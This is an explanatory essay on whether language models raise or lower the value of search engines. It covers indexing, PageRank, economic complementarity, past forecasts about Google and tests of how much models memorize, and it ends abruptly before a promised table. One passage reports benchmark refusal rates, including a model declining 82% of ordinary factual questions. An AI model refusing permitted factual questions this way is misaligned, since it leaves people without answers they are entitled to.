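# Do language models make search engines more or less valuable?

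## What are the parts of a search engine, and what would make them more or less valuable?

A search engine takes a few words from a person and returns a ranked list of web pages. Google, founded in 1998, is the dominant one, and Microsoft's Bing is among its rivals. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a huge amount of it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have been able to ask a language model many of the questions they used to type into Google. Some expect language models to replace search engines, while others expect the models to depend on them.

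A search engine combines a stored copy of the web, records of what users did, a page of results and an advertising business. It is hard to settle whether language models make search engines more or less valuable, partly because a chatbot could make one of these parts worthless and another more valuable.

### How a search engine works

No central list of web pages exists, so a search engine has to find them. According to Google's guide for website owners, its crawler, a program named Googlebot, finds new pages by following links from pages it has already visited and by reading lists of pages that site owners submit. An algorithm sets how often Googlebot returns to each site and how many pages it fetches there. Googlebot never fetches some pages, because the owner forbids it or because the page requires a login.

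Indexing comes next. Google's software analyses the text, titles, images and video on each page, groups pages with similar content, and picks one page to represent each group. It stores the output in the search index, the searchable copy of web pages from which the engine picks its results. Google does not promise to index every page it crawls, and gives low quality as one reason for leaving a page out. The index becomes outdated unless the crawler keeps revisiting pages.

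In a conventional search, where a person types a query and gets a results page, the engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them. Google says that hundreds of factors can affect the order, including the user's location, so "bicycle repair shops" brings up different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Ranking was the weak point of the engines that came before Google. MacKenzie (2025) recalls in *The Future of Search* that they relied on matching words, so a search for "skiing" could return a list of porn sites whose owners had stuffed their pages with hidden, irrelevant words.

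Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, answered this with PageRank, an algorithm that scores a page by the links other pages make to it and gives more weight to links from pages with high scores. In its simplest form the score of page $p$ is

$$r_p = \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r_q}{n_q}$$

where the sum runs over every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $n_q$ is the number of links on page $q$. Each score depends on other scores, so the engine has to solve for all of them together. It also cannot see the links into a page by looking at that page. As MacKenzie points out, it has to crawl the pages that do the linking, and since it does not know in advance which those are, it has to crawl large stretches of the web. Ranking even one page well takes a big index.

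Clicks, like links, are evidence of a page's quality. If a user clicks a result and comes straight back to the results page, the result probably wasn't useful. Engineers use records of what users searched for and clicked, called click-and-query data, to improve the ranking, and an engine with more users collects more of this data. Google may therefore be the best search engine partly because it has the most users. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its opinion on remedies in the government's antitrust case against Google, restated its earlier holding that Google's exclusive agreements with browser developers, phone makers and carriers had denied rivals the volume of queries they needed to compete.

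The person searching sees only the results page, which has links, advertisements, and sometimes maps or images. Google does not accept payment to rank ordinary results higher, but it sells separate space on the page to advertisers, and that money supports a service that is free to users. According to MacKenzie, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, of which nearly $200 billion came from advertisements shown with search results. Google isn't paid when someone clicks an ordinary link, but the website gets a referral, which is a visit that begins with a click in a search engine or a chatbot. Referrals are a large part of why site owners let crawlers visit their sites.

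An owner can supply these parts to other firms separately. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) has separate provisions for data about Google's index, data about its users, its ranked results and its text advertisements. Under it, a qualifying rival could show Google's ranked results for some of its queries without using Google's advertisements. This separation matters because a firm that builds a chatbot may badly want the index or the ranking but have no use for the rest.

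### How a language model answers, with and without an index

Given a sequence of tokens (short words or pieces of words), a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it builds an answer by doing this repeatedly. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text, mostly from public web pages. During this stage, called pre-training, software adjusts the model's billions of parameters (internal numbers) to improve its predictions. In post-training, the second stage, developers use more specialised data to make the model good at particular jobs, such as answering questions or writing code.

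A language model learns facts as it learns language. If Abraham Lincoln's year of birth appears often enough in its training text, the model will complete a question about it with 1809. Stored knowledge is what a model can state in this way from its trained parameters, without looking anything up. An index is different in kind because it holds particular documents, each with an address and a date of last visit, and the engine can give the user the document itself. The parameters contain no such list, and the model composes a new answer each time.

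This gives language models two weaknesses, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes as problems of recency and factuality. Training stops at some date, so a model whose data ended in October 2024 could not have answered a question about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. Retraining takes weeks or months. And when the training data contain little or nothing about a subject, the model may still produce a fluent, plausible answer that is false, which people in the field call a hallucination.

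Retrieval is the usual remedy for both. When a person asks a question, software fetches documents from an index and passes their text to the model along with the question. Engineers use "grounding" to mean basing the model's answer on such documents. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, use "AI search" for a system that retrieves information from the web and uses a language model to write an answer from it. Some AI search takes place inside assistants, which are chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Google also puts AI search on its own search pages. AI Overviews, introduced in 2024, are model-written summaries above the ordinary results. AI Mode is a conversational search page with the model's answer instead of the list of links.

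The same assistant needs a search index for some requests and not for others. It can polish a letter without one, but needs one to answer a question about this morning's prices. Shi and colleagues note that only some ChatGPT sessions involve web retrieval. The uses of assistants and search engines also overlap only partly. Executives of Google and OpenAI both described the overlap to the court as a Venn diagram, explaining that people ask factual questions of both but had not gone to search engines to write code or make videos.

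Which parts of a search engine an answer uses depends on whether the model answers from its parameters or from retrieved pages. If someone gets a recipe from a model's parameters, the search company plays no part. If the assistant looks the recipe up, it uses a search engine's index and ranking, but no person sees a results page or the advertisements on it. With an AI Overview, the person is still on Google's page, next to Google's advertisements, and the website with the recipe may lose out instead of Google.

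### Substitutes, complements and derived demand

Economists classify a pair of goods by what happens to demand for one when the price of the other changes. The measure is the cross-price elasticity of demand. For conventional searches $s$ and assistants $a$ it is

$$E_{sa} = \frac{\%\ \text{change in quantity of } s}{\%\ \text{change in price of } a}$$

Two goods are substitutes if their cross-price elasticity is positive and complements if it is negative. Macmillan's *The Cross-Price Elasticity of Demand* gives the textbook examples. When hot dogs get more expensive, people buy more hamburgers, which are a substitute, and fewer buns, which are a complement. Suppose assistants become 10% cheaper. If people then make 2% fewer conventional searches, the elasticity is $-2/-10 = +0.2$ and the two are substitutes, though not close ones. If people make 2% more, it is $-0.2$ and they are complements.

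Most people pay no money for either a search engine or an assistant, so "price" here has to mean the time and trouble of getting a good answer. An assistant's price in this sense falls when it becomes faster or more accurate.

The effect also need not be the same for every search. Shi and colleagues observe that an assistant's answer may replace a query, but may also introduce a topic or source that leads the person to search more. They add that much depends on what the search is for. An answer can fully supply a calculation or a paragraph of text, but not a particular video or a discussion that someone wants to join. An average effect of zero across the population could therefore mean that assistants don't change how much anyone searches, or that large increases and decreases cancel out.

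The complements discussed so far are complements in use, where the same person wants both goods. Someone who asks an assistant for a shortlist of hotels and then looks each one up on Google is using the two as complements. But goods can also be complements in production, where a firm combines them to make something else. In that case, the customer's habits are little evidence of whether the goods are complements. A person might give up conventional search for an assistant that relies on a search index more each year.

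To state the idea exactly, let $q(m, i)$ be the quality of an assistant's answers, where $m$ is the quality of the model and $i$ the quality of the index behind it. The model and the index are complements in production if

$$\frac{\partial^2 q}{\partial m\,\partial i} > 0$$

In words, a given improvement to the index raises answer quality more when the model is better. This is a stronger claim than $\partial q/\partial i > 0$, which means only that a better index improves answers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard testimony that Microsoft's Copilot assistant relies heavily on how Bing ranks its results, and that such products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead to poor answers. That testimony supports the weaker claim, but it doesn't show whether a better index helps more or less as models improve.

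A toy model shows why it could go either way. Suppose a model can answer a share $k$ of questions correctly from stored knowledge. For the rest it has to look things up. The index contains what it needs with probability $i$, and the model finds the right passage and uses it properly with probability $r$. Then

$$q = k + (1-k)\,r\,i$$

and an extra unit of index quality is worth $(1-k)\,r$. With $k = 0.5$ and $r = 0.6$ that comes to 0.30. Make the model better at using documents, so that $r$ rises to 0.9, and the figure climbs to 0.45: the model and the index are complements. Make it better at remembering instead, so that $k$ rises to 0.8 and $r$ stays put, and the figure drops to 0.12: they are substitutes. A new model usually improves in both respects. If $r$ goes to 0.9 while $k$ goes only to 0.6, the index gains (0.36), but if $k$ goes all the way to 0.8, it loses (0.18). The positive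 cross-derivative is therefore a hypothesis about which kind of improvement dominates. The toy model also holds the questions fixed, and people may well bring harder and more recent ones to a better assistant, which would push $k$ back down.

The value of an index also depends on how many answers people want. Demand for an input is derived when buyers want it only for what they can make with it. Bakers, for example, buy flour because their customers want bread. An index can be worth a great deal even if no one visits its results page, provided that assistants send it enough machine queries, which are searches that software issues. The volume of this derived demand is roughly the number of questions people ask, times the share that need retrieval, times the number of machine queries for each of those.

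High demand for search indexes does not guarantee a high price for any particular one. If several firms offer equally good indexes, or if an assistant's maker can build its own at a tolerable cost, competition keeps the price near the cost of running an index. The owner of the only good index is in a much stronger position. Demand from assistants also does not benefit every part of a search engine equally. When an assistant sends a query, no person sees the search engine's advertisements. The search company also gets little of the click-and-query data that ordinary use produces, because any sign that the person was satisfied with the answer appears in the assistant and not on the results page.

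### Four meanings of "value"

"Valuable" can mean at least four things for a search engine, so two people can agree on every fact about one and still disagree about whether it has become more valuable.

- Use by people is how often they choose to search. Records of household browsing and counts of queries bear on this.
- Profit to the owner is what the search company keeps after its costs. The evidence lies in search companies' revenue and in what it costs them to have a model write an answer.
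- The price others would pay for access is what an index, a feed of ranked results or a set of click records would fetch from another firm. Tests of how much a model can store bear on it, as do the fees AI companies pay, the cost of building a rival index and the terms on which courts and regulators make Google share.
- Benefit to society takes in everyone, including people who get answers and people who run websites. Measurements of website traffic, and of whether sites go on publishing, bear on this.

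A single change can move these in opposite directions. Suppose a search engine handles 1,000 conventional searches a day and earns 5 cents from each, or $50 in total. People then start asking an assistant 300 of those questions instead, and the assistant sends two machine queries to the engine's index to answer each one.

Use by people has fallen by 30%. Others would pay more for access than before, because the assistant's maker previously had no use for the index and now wants 600 lookups a day. Leaving costs aside, whether the owner's income rises or falls depends on the fee per lookup. The remaining 700 searches bring in $35, down from $50 for the original 1,000. At 1 cent per lookup the total is $41, at 3 cents it is $53, and the owner breaks even at 2.5 cents. The people who asked the other 300 questions may get better answers than before, and the websites that supplied the material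 may get fewer visitors, but neither change appears in the owner's accounts.

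## What do the rival arguments say, and how have their forecasts fared?

More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, researchers were arguing for and against the idea that a language model could make the search index obsolete. Two further arguments became prominent once AI answers reached the public: that search companies will absorb the models, and that AI answers will starve the websites an index depends on. These four arguments mostly concern different parts of a search engine, although people tend to present them as rivals. Someone could believe both that the results page will disappear and that the index will become more valuable.

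### Could a model take over the index?

*Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) makes the most ambitious case for replacement. All four authors worked at Google Research, though they labelled the paper a research proposal, not a roadmap for any Google product.

The paper begins by arguing that people with questions would like to consult an expert, but a search engine gives them a list of pages to open, compare and judge. If software could answer as well as an expert, they would prefer it to the list. The paper makes an exception for people who want to reach a particular website or buy something, because a list of links works well for them.

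Metzler and colleagues asked what would happen if we "got rid of the notion of the index altogether" and trained one model to hold everything in the documents. Training would replace indexing, and running the model would replace fetching and ranking.

"Rethinking Search" acknowledges that an ordinary language model can't reliably point readers to sources, because it learns that the sky is blue without learning which documents say so. The paper proposes a "corpus model", trained on document identifiers along with words. This model could produce the identifiers of documents relevant to a query without using an index, and could also write answers to questions and cite sources. The paper gives the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns pages with snippets, and an ordinary language model returns a fluent paragraph but no indication of how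 authoritative it is. The corpus model would return a paragraph covering both benefits and risks, with references.

How to build one was an open question, and two of the obstacles they listed are especially serious for the web. If every document gets its own identifier in the model's vocabulary, the model grows with each page, and the number of web pages has no upper limit. It was also unclear how to add a new page to a trained model without training it again.

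Direct answers alone would draw users away from the results page, but the index would lose its value only if a model held the same information, accurately and up to date. So far, AI companies have kept sending queries to an index even as their models improved, which counts against the claim that a model can replace one. The testimony about Copilot's reliance on Bing came four years after the paper.

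### The case for keeping the index

Omar Khattab, Christopher Potts and Matei Zaharia of Stanford replied within two months in *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search* (Stanford HAI, 2021). Their main worry was provenance, or where a piece of information came from. Suppose someone asks a model when Stanford was founded and gets 1891, the year the first students enrolled, instead of 1885. Asking the model for its source doesn't help much, because it generates the name of a source the same way it generated the date, so the person still has to find a page and read it.

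They also had two practical objections. An engine can update the entry for one page in a few milliseconds, but a model must be retrained to take in new facts, and they estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, probably cost more than $10 million. An engine can also delete a page that is offensive, misleading or subject to a legal request for removal, whereas nobody had a reliable way to remove a page's content from a trained model.

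The Stanford HAI essay still recommends using language models in search, to improve the index. A model turns each page and each query into a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning, and the engine looks for pages whose numbers closely match the query's. The engine can then find relevant pages that share few words with the query, and each result can still be traced to its source. Such a system can also write answers. If asked which most valuable player of a game umpired by Red Flaherty reached the Baseball Hall of Fame, it could name Sandy Koufax and link each step of the reasoning to a different Wikipedia page. The Stanford group's system, Baleen, had recently raised accuracy from 15% to 57% on HoVer, a test that requires combining information from several pages.

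These points show that a model does better with an index than without one. Many people also claim that better models make the index *more* valuable, but that needs another premise. In the toy model above, an extra unit of index quality was worth $(1-k)\,r$, where $k$ is how much the model remembers and $r$ is how well it uses what it looks up. For questions about this morning's news, $k$ is zero however good the model is, so the extra unit is worth $r$, which rises as models become better readers. For the date of a famous battle, $k$ is close to one and the index adds almost nothing. The argument for complementarity is therefore strongest for documents that are new, obscure or private, and its overall force depends on how many of people's questions are about such documents.

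The clearest case for search becoming more valuable is a company's own files. Ulf Zetterberg argued in *ChatGPT won’t kill Google* (Information Age, 2023) that chatbots make search more important to businesses. A model trained on the public web lacks information about a firm's contracts, and training it on them is slow and expensive. Search software can instead fetch the relevant files and pass them to the model, leaving out any the employee isn't allowed to see. Better search results make the model's answer more reliable. Zetterberg was co-CEO of Sinequa, which sells such software, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but his reasoning still seems right for private files. It is a weaker argument for Google becoming more valuable, because a company doesn't need an index of the public web to search its own contracts.

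The case that language models and search engines complement each other would be much weaker if each new generation of models looked things up less often without losing accuracy. The 2021 exchange could not settle whether that would happen, because neither side had tested how much of the web a model can store.

### What a single answer leaves out

In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) disputed the replacement argument's other premise, that an answer is better than a list. They argued that people search to explore, compare, learn and check sources, and that getting an answer quickly can hinder all of these. They borrowed a scheme that classifies searches by four two-way choices: whether the person is looking for a known item or scanning, picking something out or learning, specifying what they want or recognising it on sight, and seeking the item itself or information about it. The combinations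 give 16 kinds of search. They accepted that a chatbot can help with the simplest kind, in which someone knows exactly what they want to look up.

Shah and Bender's examples are more persuasive than their scheme. A tenant asks who can help them avoid eviction. The web has pages from local governments, charities and predatory companies, but the tenant wouldn't see that range in a single blended answer. Someone buying a mattress may not know what it should cost or which features matter until they have browsed for a while. An American who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse may not realise that the right number depends on their hospital or insurer. A results page shows the names of the organisations, so the person might notice. Shah and Bender expected a model to give a plausible phone number without that clue.

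They also argued that language models learn only the form of language and so cannot reason or do arithmetic. Models have since become very good at mathematics, so this part of the paper now looks wrong. The nurse example is also weaker now, because a current assistant can ask which insurer the person has.

The closest thing to a reply is already in *Rethinking Search*, where Metzler and colleagues asked that generated answers draw on authoritative sources, identify those sources and represent diverse perspectives. Later products met some of these requests. Judge Mehta found in the Google antitrust case, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), that chatbots often include citations and links. Shah and Bender had anticipated this defence and thought it too weak, because telling readers that opinions differ doesn't tell them how well supported each opinion is or what sort of source it comes from.

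Their paper works through imagined cases and reports no experiment with users, so it doesn't show how often people need what a list provides. Some later evidence fits their view. Mehta found in 2025 that people were not using chatbots to navigate to particular websites, and that chatbots had not so far taken commercial queries from search engines. But habit, or chatbots still being poor at shopping, would explain those findings equally well. Even if Shah and Bender are right, they have defended only the results page and browsing, and an index could keep its value without either.

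### Why the search company might come out ahead

Google argues that it can combine search and AI. It already has the index, the models and a page that people open out of habit. If it puts a model's answer on that page, people will find they can ask harder questions and will search more. As long as Google can sell advertisements beside the answers, it will gain from language models, even though they were expected to ruin its search business.

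Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, made this case to investors in October 2025, saying that AI was driving "an expansionary moment for Search". According to Pichai (2025), query growth had sped up that quarter, mostly because of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and commercial queries had grown too. AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users, and its American queries had doubled over the quarter. In the antitrust case, Mehta found a more modest increase of 1.5 to 2% in Google's American queries since the company introduced AI Overviews.

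An increase in queries is limited evidence, because someone who has to rephrase a question three times adds three to the count. The total also doesn't show which questions people have taken elsewhere, and the figures from the earnings call come from a company whose share price depends on them. Still, the figures make it unlikely that users have left in large numbers.

Absorption also requires the new searches to earn money. The strongest evidence against it would be query counts rising while search revenue fell, because Google would then be keeping its users by moving them to a less profitable page. By autumn 2026 there was a mild sign of this. Google's search revenue was still growing, but Southern (2026), in *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why*, reported that the growth had slowed for a second straight quarter, with AI Mode's lower earnings among the reasons given.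 Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, likewise concluded that AI Mode was growing faster than its revenue.

### Why the websites might lose

The erosion argument starts with site owners, who supply the index largely in return for referrals. When a model's answer satisfies readers, fewer of them click through, and the site earns less from advertising and subscriptions. Some owners will then publish less or block crawlers, leaving less in the index worth finding. Search companies could still profit from AI answers for years while this happened, so the argument is compatible with absorption. It also counts against the view that models will make the index more valuable, because an index of pages that nobody updates isn't worth much to a model.

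The first step in this argument has the most evidence. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that AI summaries were reducing clicks to websites, and some search specialists agreed, according to Stuff (2025). Google disputed this. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, published that August, it described total clicks to websites as "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier and said it was sending slightly more "quality clicks", those where the user doesn't quickly return to the results.

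Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* points out that Google's post contains no figures for any of this. Even if Google is right that people search more while total clicks stay level, each search sends fewer visitors to websites, which partly supports the other side. Suppose 100 searches used to produce 50 clicks. If people now make 110 searches and still click 50 times, the click rate has dropped from 50% to about 45%.

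For the argument to hold, websites must also respond to the fall in clicks by publishing less or blocking crawlers. If the sites most exposed to AI answers kept publishing as much as before and allowing crawlers in, the threat to the index would look much smaller, however much traffic they had lost.

### Buchheit's year or two

Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail, made the replacement argument's best-known dated forecast. On 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, he wrote on Twitter that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption." Hearing (2023) reported in *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* that he expected AI to eliminate the results page, where Google makes most of its money. He compared this with what Google had done to the yellow pages. He also thought that catching up on AI wouldn't save Google, because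 it could not fully deploy the technology without destroying the most valuable part of its business.

"Total disruption" is vague, but the rest of the forecast is specific enough to check. By December 2024, people would have had to stop using results pages, or Google's income from them would have had to collapse. Neither happened. The nearly $200 billion in search advertising mentioned earlier was for 2024, the year of the deadline. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Google's paid clicks were up 8% on the year before and the price per click was up 4%. Together, these imply that advertisers were spending about 12% more on clicks.

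The prediction about Google's dilemma has mostly done badly too. Google put AI Overviews on the results page and built AI Mode next to it. Its revenue from search and related advertising then grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Revenue would not have grown this fast if Google were destroying the most valuable part of its business. But AI Mode does earn less, as Buchheit would have expected, and his prediction has not quite been tested, because he said "fully deploy" and Google has not yet moved all its users to AI Mode.

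Buchheit was much more accurate about the mechanism. He expected the index to survive, and wrote that AI would use "the old search engine backend" to gather information and links, then summarise them for the user, doing in an instant what takes a human researcher many minutes. AI search works roughly this way today. Although Buchheit is the most famous person to have predicted Google's ruin, he agreed with the Stanford researchers about the index and disagreed with the ones at Google.

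### Gartner's 25%

In February 2024, the research firm Gartner predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026. It reasoned that chatbots were becoming "substitute answer engines" and would take queries from traditional search engines. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* noted at the time that the forecast seemed aggressive, since Bing had gained hardly any market share in 2023 despite having a chatbot.

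Gartner didn't give a starting year or define "traditional" in its press release. The plain reading is that people would make a quarter fewer searches on engines such as Google and Bing. That could only happen if searches on Google fell. Google told the court that it had 80% of all search queries even before the period of its illegal agreements. At that share, the total would fall by only 20% even if every other search engine closed, and by less if Google's share were higher.

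In October 2026, Google's Pichai said that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly pace in five years, according to *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Google is hardly a neutral source, but the search analyst Rand Fishkin also held that ChatGPT was not eroding Google's search volume, as Near Media's *Court Chickens Out, Bigger Pie, Bottom Ad, EU Blinks* noted in September 2025. Taken at face value, these reports suggest the forecast was wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size.

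A defender of Gartner could say that a question typed into AI Mode isn't a traditional search. There is something to this. AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones, according to Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, and what comes back is a conversation. If Google's total has grown by a fraction $g$ since the forecast, and AI Mode accounts for a share $a$ of the new total, then traditional searches have fallen by a quarter when

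$$(1+g)(1-a) = 0.75$$

For example, if total growth is 10%, $a$ is 0.32, so AI Mode would need nearly a third of all Google's queries. With its forecast, Gartner warned advertisers that search marketing would lose ground to chatbots. Even a share that large would not support this warning, because the users in this scenario would have stayed on Google.

### Cue and the Safari figures

Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, gave what looked like the first hard evidence that AI was replacing search engines. Testifying in the Google antitrust case in May 2025, he said that searches in Safari, Apple's web browser, had fallen the month before. "That has never happened in 22 years," he said (Search Engine Land, *Google searches in Apple's Safari fall for first time in 22 years*). He blamed AI for the drop and believed that AI search providers would eventually replace standard search engines. Fortune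 (2025) reported that Apple was considering adding more AI features to Safari's search.

Google's shares fell 10%, and the company said the same day that it was still seeing overall growth in queries, including "an increase in total queries coming from Apple's devices and platforms". Its statement did not mention Safari or give any figures.

Apple and Google could both be telling the truth, as the technology writer Siegler argued at the time. Safari is only one way to reach Google from an iPhone, and in its statement Google pointedly mentioned its own app, voice searches and Google Lens, which searches with the phone's camera. If someone who makes ten Google searches a day in Safari moves four of them to the Google app, Safari's count drops by 40% and Google's doesn't change. Cue's explanation holds only if the missing searches went to chatbots, and he offered no data on where they went.

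Cue also had a reason to favour that explanation. Apple receives about $20 billion a year from Google, and Evans (2025) observed that a court would be less likely to interfere with those payments if it believed the search market was already competitive. Mehta treated the testimony cautiously. He found that AI products "may be having some impact" on the use of search engines but had not eliminated the need for them, and that the Safari decline was "perhaps" due to chatbots.

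Cue's statement is probably accurate about one browser in one month. His forecast has no date, so it can't be proved wrong outright. But eighteen months after he spoke in the spring of 2025, Google was reporting faster growth in queries than when he made the forecast, and the change he predicted would "eventually" come had not yet appeared in its totals.

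## Can a language model store what a search index stores?

The 2021 proposal to replace the index with a model assumed that the model could store the index's contents. Researchers have since estimated how much information a model's parameters can hold, and have tested what models recall from them and how much models improve when they can look things up. A model can replace some of what an index stores, but it is a very poor substitute for the rest.

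### How much fits

Memorization is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model can often predict the next word of a sentence it has never seen. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn. A model can predict such a string only if it has stored it. They measured storage by compression. If a string takes 1,000 bits to encode without the model and 200 bits with it, the model has stored 800 bits. They trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings until the total it stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

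At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters can hold

$$\frac{3.6 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} = 4.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bytes} = 450\ \text{GB}$$

Google says its index covers hundreds of billions of web pages and is "well over 100,000,000 gigabytes in size". The ratio of the model's capacity to the index's size is about 1 to 220,000. Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. That would give it room for 1,260 GB and bring the ratio to about 1 to 79,000.

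The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with a trillion is a long extrapolation. It is also a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to pack the data. An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits. But an error of a factor of two, or even ten, would matter little compared with a ratio of 220,000.

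A more serious problem is that the two sides of the ratio measure different things. Google compares its index to the one at the back of a book, with an entry for every word on every page, and the index also records signals such as how fresh a page is. The pages contain markup as well as text, many of them repeat each other, and text compresses well. If, for illustration, the index covers 300 billion pages, it holds about 330 KB per page. If a typical page has 5 KB of text that compresses to 1 KB, and four in five pages only repeat other pages, 60,000 GB of compressed text remains. That is about 130 times what a trillion-parameter model can hold and about 50 times what Kimi K3 can.

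People also ask about only a small part of what is on the web. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that a model with a trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, if it trained on them 100 times. The facts most people want could therefore fit in a model of that size.

Some of a model's capacity has to go to grammar and reasoning, though, and models don't store real text the way they store random strings. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorised passages until they reached capacity, then began to lose the details of individual passages as they learned general patterns. Learning these patterns makes a language model useful, but it also means that a model trained on far more text than it can hold won't contain most of the documents.

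### Rare facts

Li tested how obscure a fact models can recall, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. A model with half a billion parameters can answer the easiest. Some of the hardest ask for the research field of a computer scientist whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, and the model must also name a paper, system or colleague to show that it has the right person.

Across 93 models of known size, those with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. Kandpal and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023, with accuracy on rare facts rising in a straight line against the logarithm of model size. More surprisingly, Li also found that among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled hardly more than older ones of the same size. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to tell apart from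 zero.

Reasoning has followed a very different course. According to research that Li cites, the model size needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. Li argues that better methods can compress a skill, but nobody can work out the founding year of a provincial football club from general principles, so the model has to use parameters to store it.

In the toy model from earlier, a better index is worth $(1-k)\,r$, where $k$ is memory and $r$ is skill at using documents. If Li is right, better training raises $r$ without making the language model bigger, while raising $k$ on obscure questions takes a bigger one, which favours the index.

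Scores without search, which researchers call closed-book scores, have nevertheless risen a lot. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of Li's questions and Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a closed-book test of 2,104 questions on subjects that many users care about, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer is in Wikipedia, but the test includes only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63.2% of them and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 76.4%. Google doesn't publish the size of either model, so it isn't clear whether the newer one is better at storing facts or just bigger.

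These scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed duplicates and wrong answers from an OpenAI set of short factual questions, leaving 1,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at the time, 55.6 out of 100, on a scale that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. When the research group Epoch AI ran the same questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that the group began telling models in August 2026 that a wrong guess carried no penalty, and the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

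The refusals make it harder to compare models' memories, but they also affect how much a search index is needed. A model that won't answer from memory has to look the answer up or leave the user without one, even if its parameters contain the answer.

### Recent facts, and facts that change by the minute

Making a model larger doesn't help it with events that happened after its training stopped. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a set of 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before the set was built. It leaves out major news stories, which companies can quickly add to a model through further training. Without search, every model tested scored below 2%.

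Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found the same divide within one model, GPT-4o, which could choose whether to search. It correctly gave the capitals of all 249 countries and territories without searching, but when asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it answered that he was alive. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but newer ones also have training cut-offs.

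Stored knowledge is least useful for questions about prices, stock levels and opening hours, because a company that takes weeks to retrain a model can't keep up with a price that changes every hour. The usual tests leave out such questions because a test needs answers that don't change. LiveBrowseComp has no questions about league standings or box-office totals, and Cheng and colleagues kept only search questions whose answers were unlikely to change within five years. Scores on these tests therefore don't measure how well models answer questions whose answers change quickly.

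A crawled index isn't ideal for changing data either, because it is only as fresh as the crawler's last visit. Google fills some of the gap with partnerships and data feeds, such as travel times from local transit agencies. Changing data makes retrieval valuable, but some of that value goes to whoever supplies the data. An assistant that can query a shop's stock system directly may need a search index to find the shop, but not to check whether the shoes are in stock.

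### Where an answer came from

An experiment by Morris and colleagues supports the Stanford objection about provenance. They gave models the opening of a passage from the training text and checked whether the models could continue it word for word. With a very small training set, the models always could. As the set grew, their success rate fell until it nearly matched their rate on passages outside the training set. By then, a correct continuation was little evidence that the model had been trained on that passage, let alone evidence of which page it came from. The models were small and each passage appeared only once, so models would more reliably reproduce a famous text that thousands of sites quote.

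Models have become better at recalling real titles and names. For years, Li has asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Most readers would find the two lists equally convincing, and would need a search index to find the official records that show which is real.

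### The same questions with and without search

The most direct way to measure what retrieval adds is to ask a model the same questions with and without search. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions, suits this comparison. Its writers started with an answer and worked backwards to a question whose clues are scattered across the web. In a trial for LiveBrowseComp, people who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 88.0% with search, or 93.3% as a team of agents, according to R&D World (2026).

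A model that scores well with search may already have known the answers. LiveBrowseComp found that MiniMax M2.5, without tools, still got 44.5% of BrowseComp questions right in at least one of four attempts. When models did have tools, more than half of their queries came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had just read, so they were often using the web to check a guess.

The table gives scores with and without tools on BrowseComp and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions written by experts. The BrowseComp figures are from *LiveBrowseComp* and are for the best of four attempts. The others are from R&D World.

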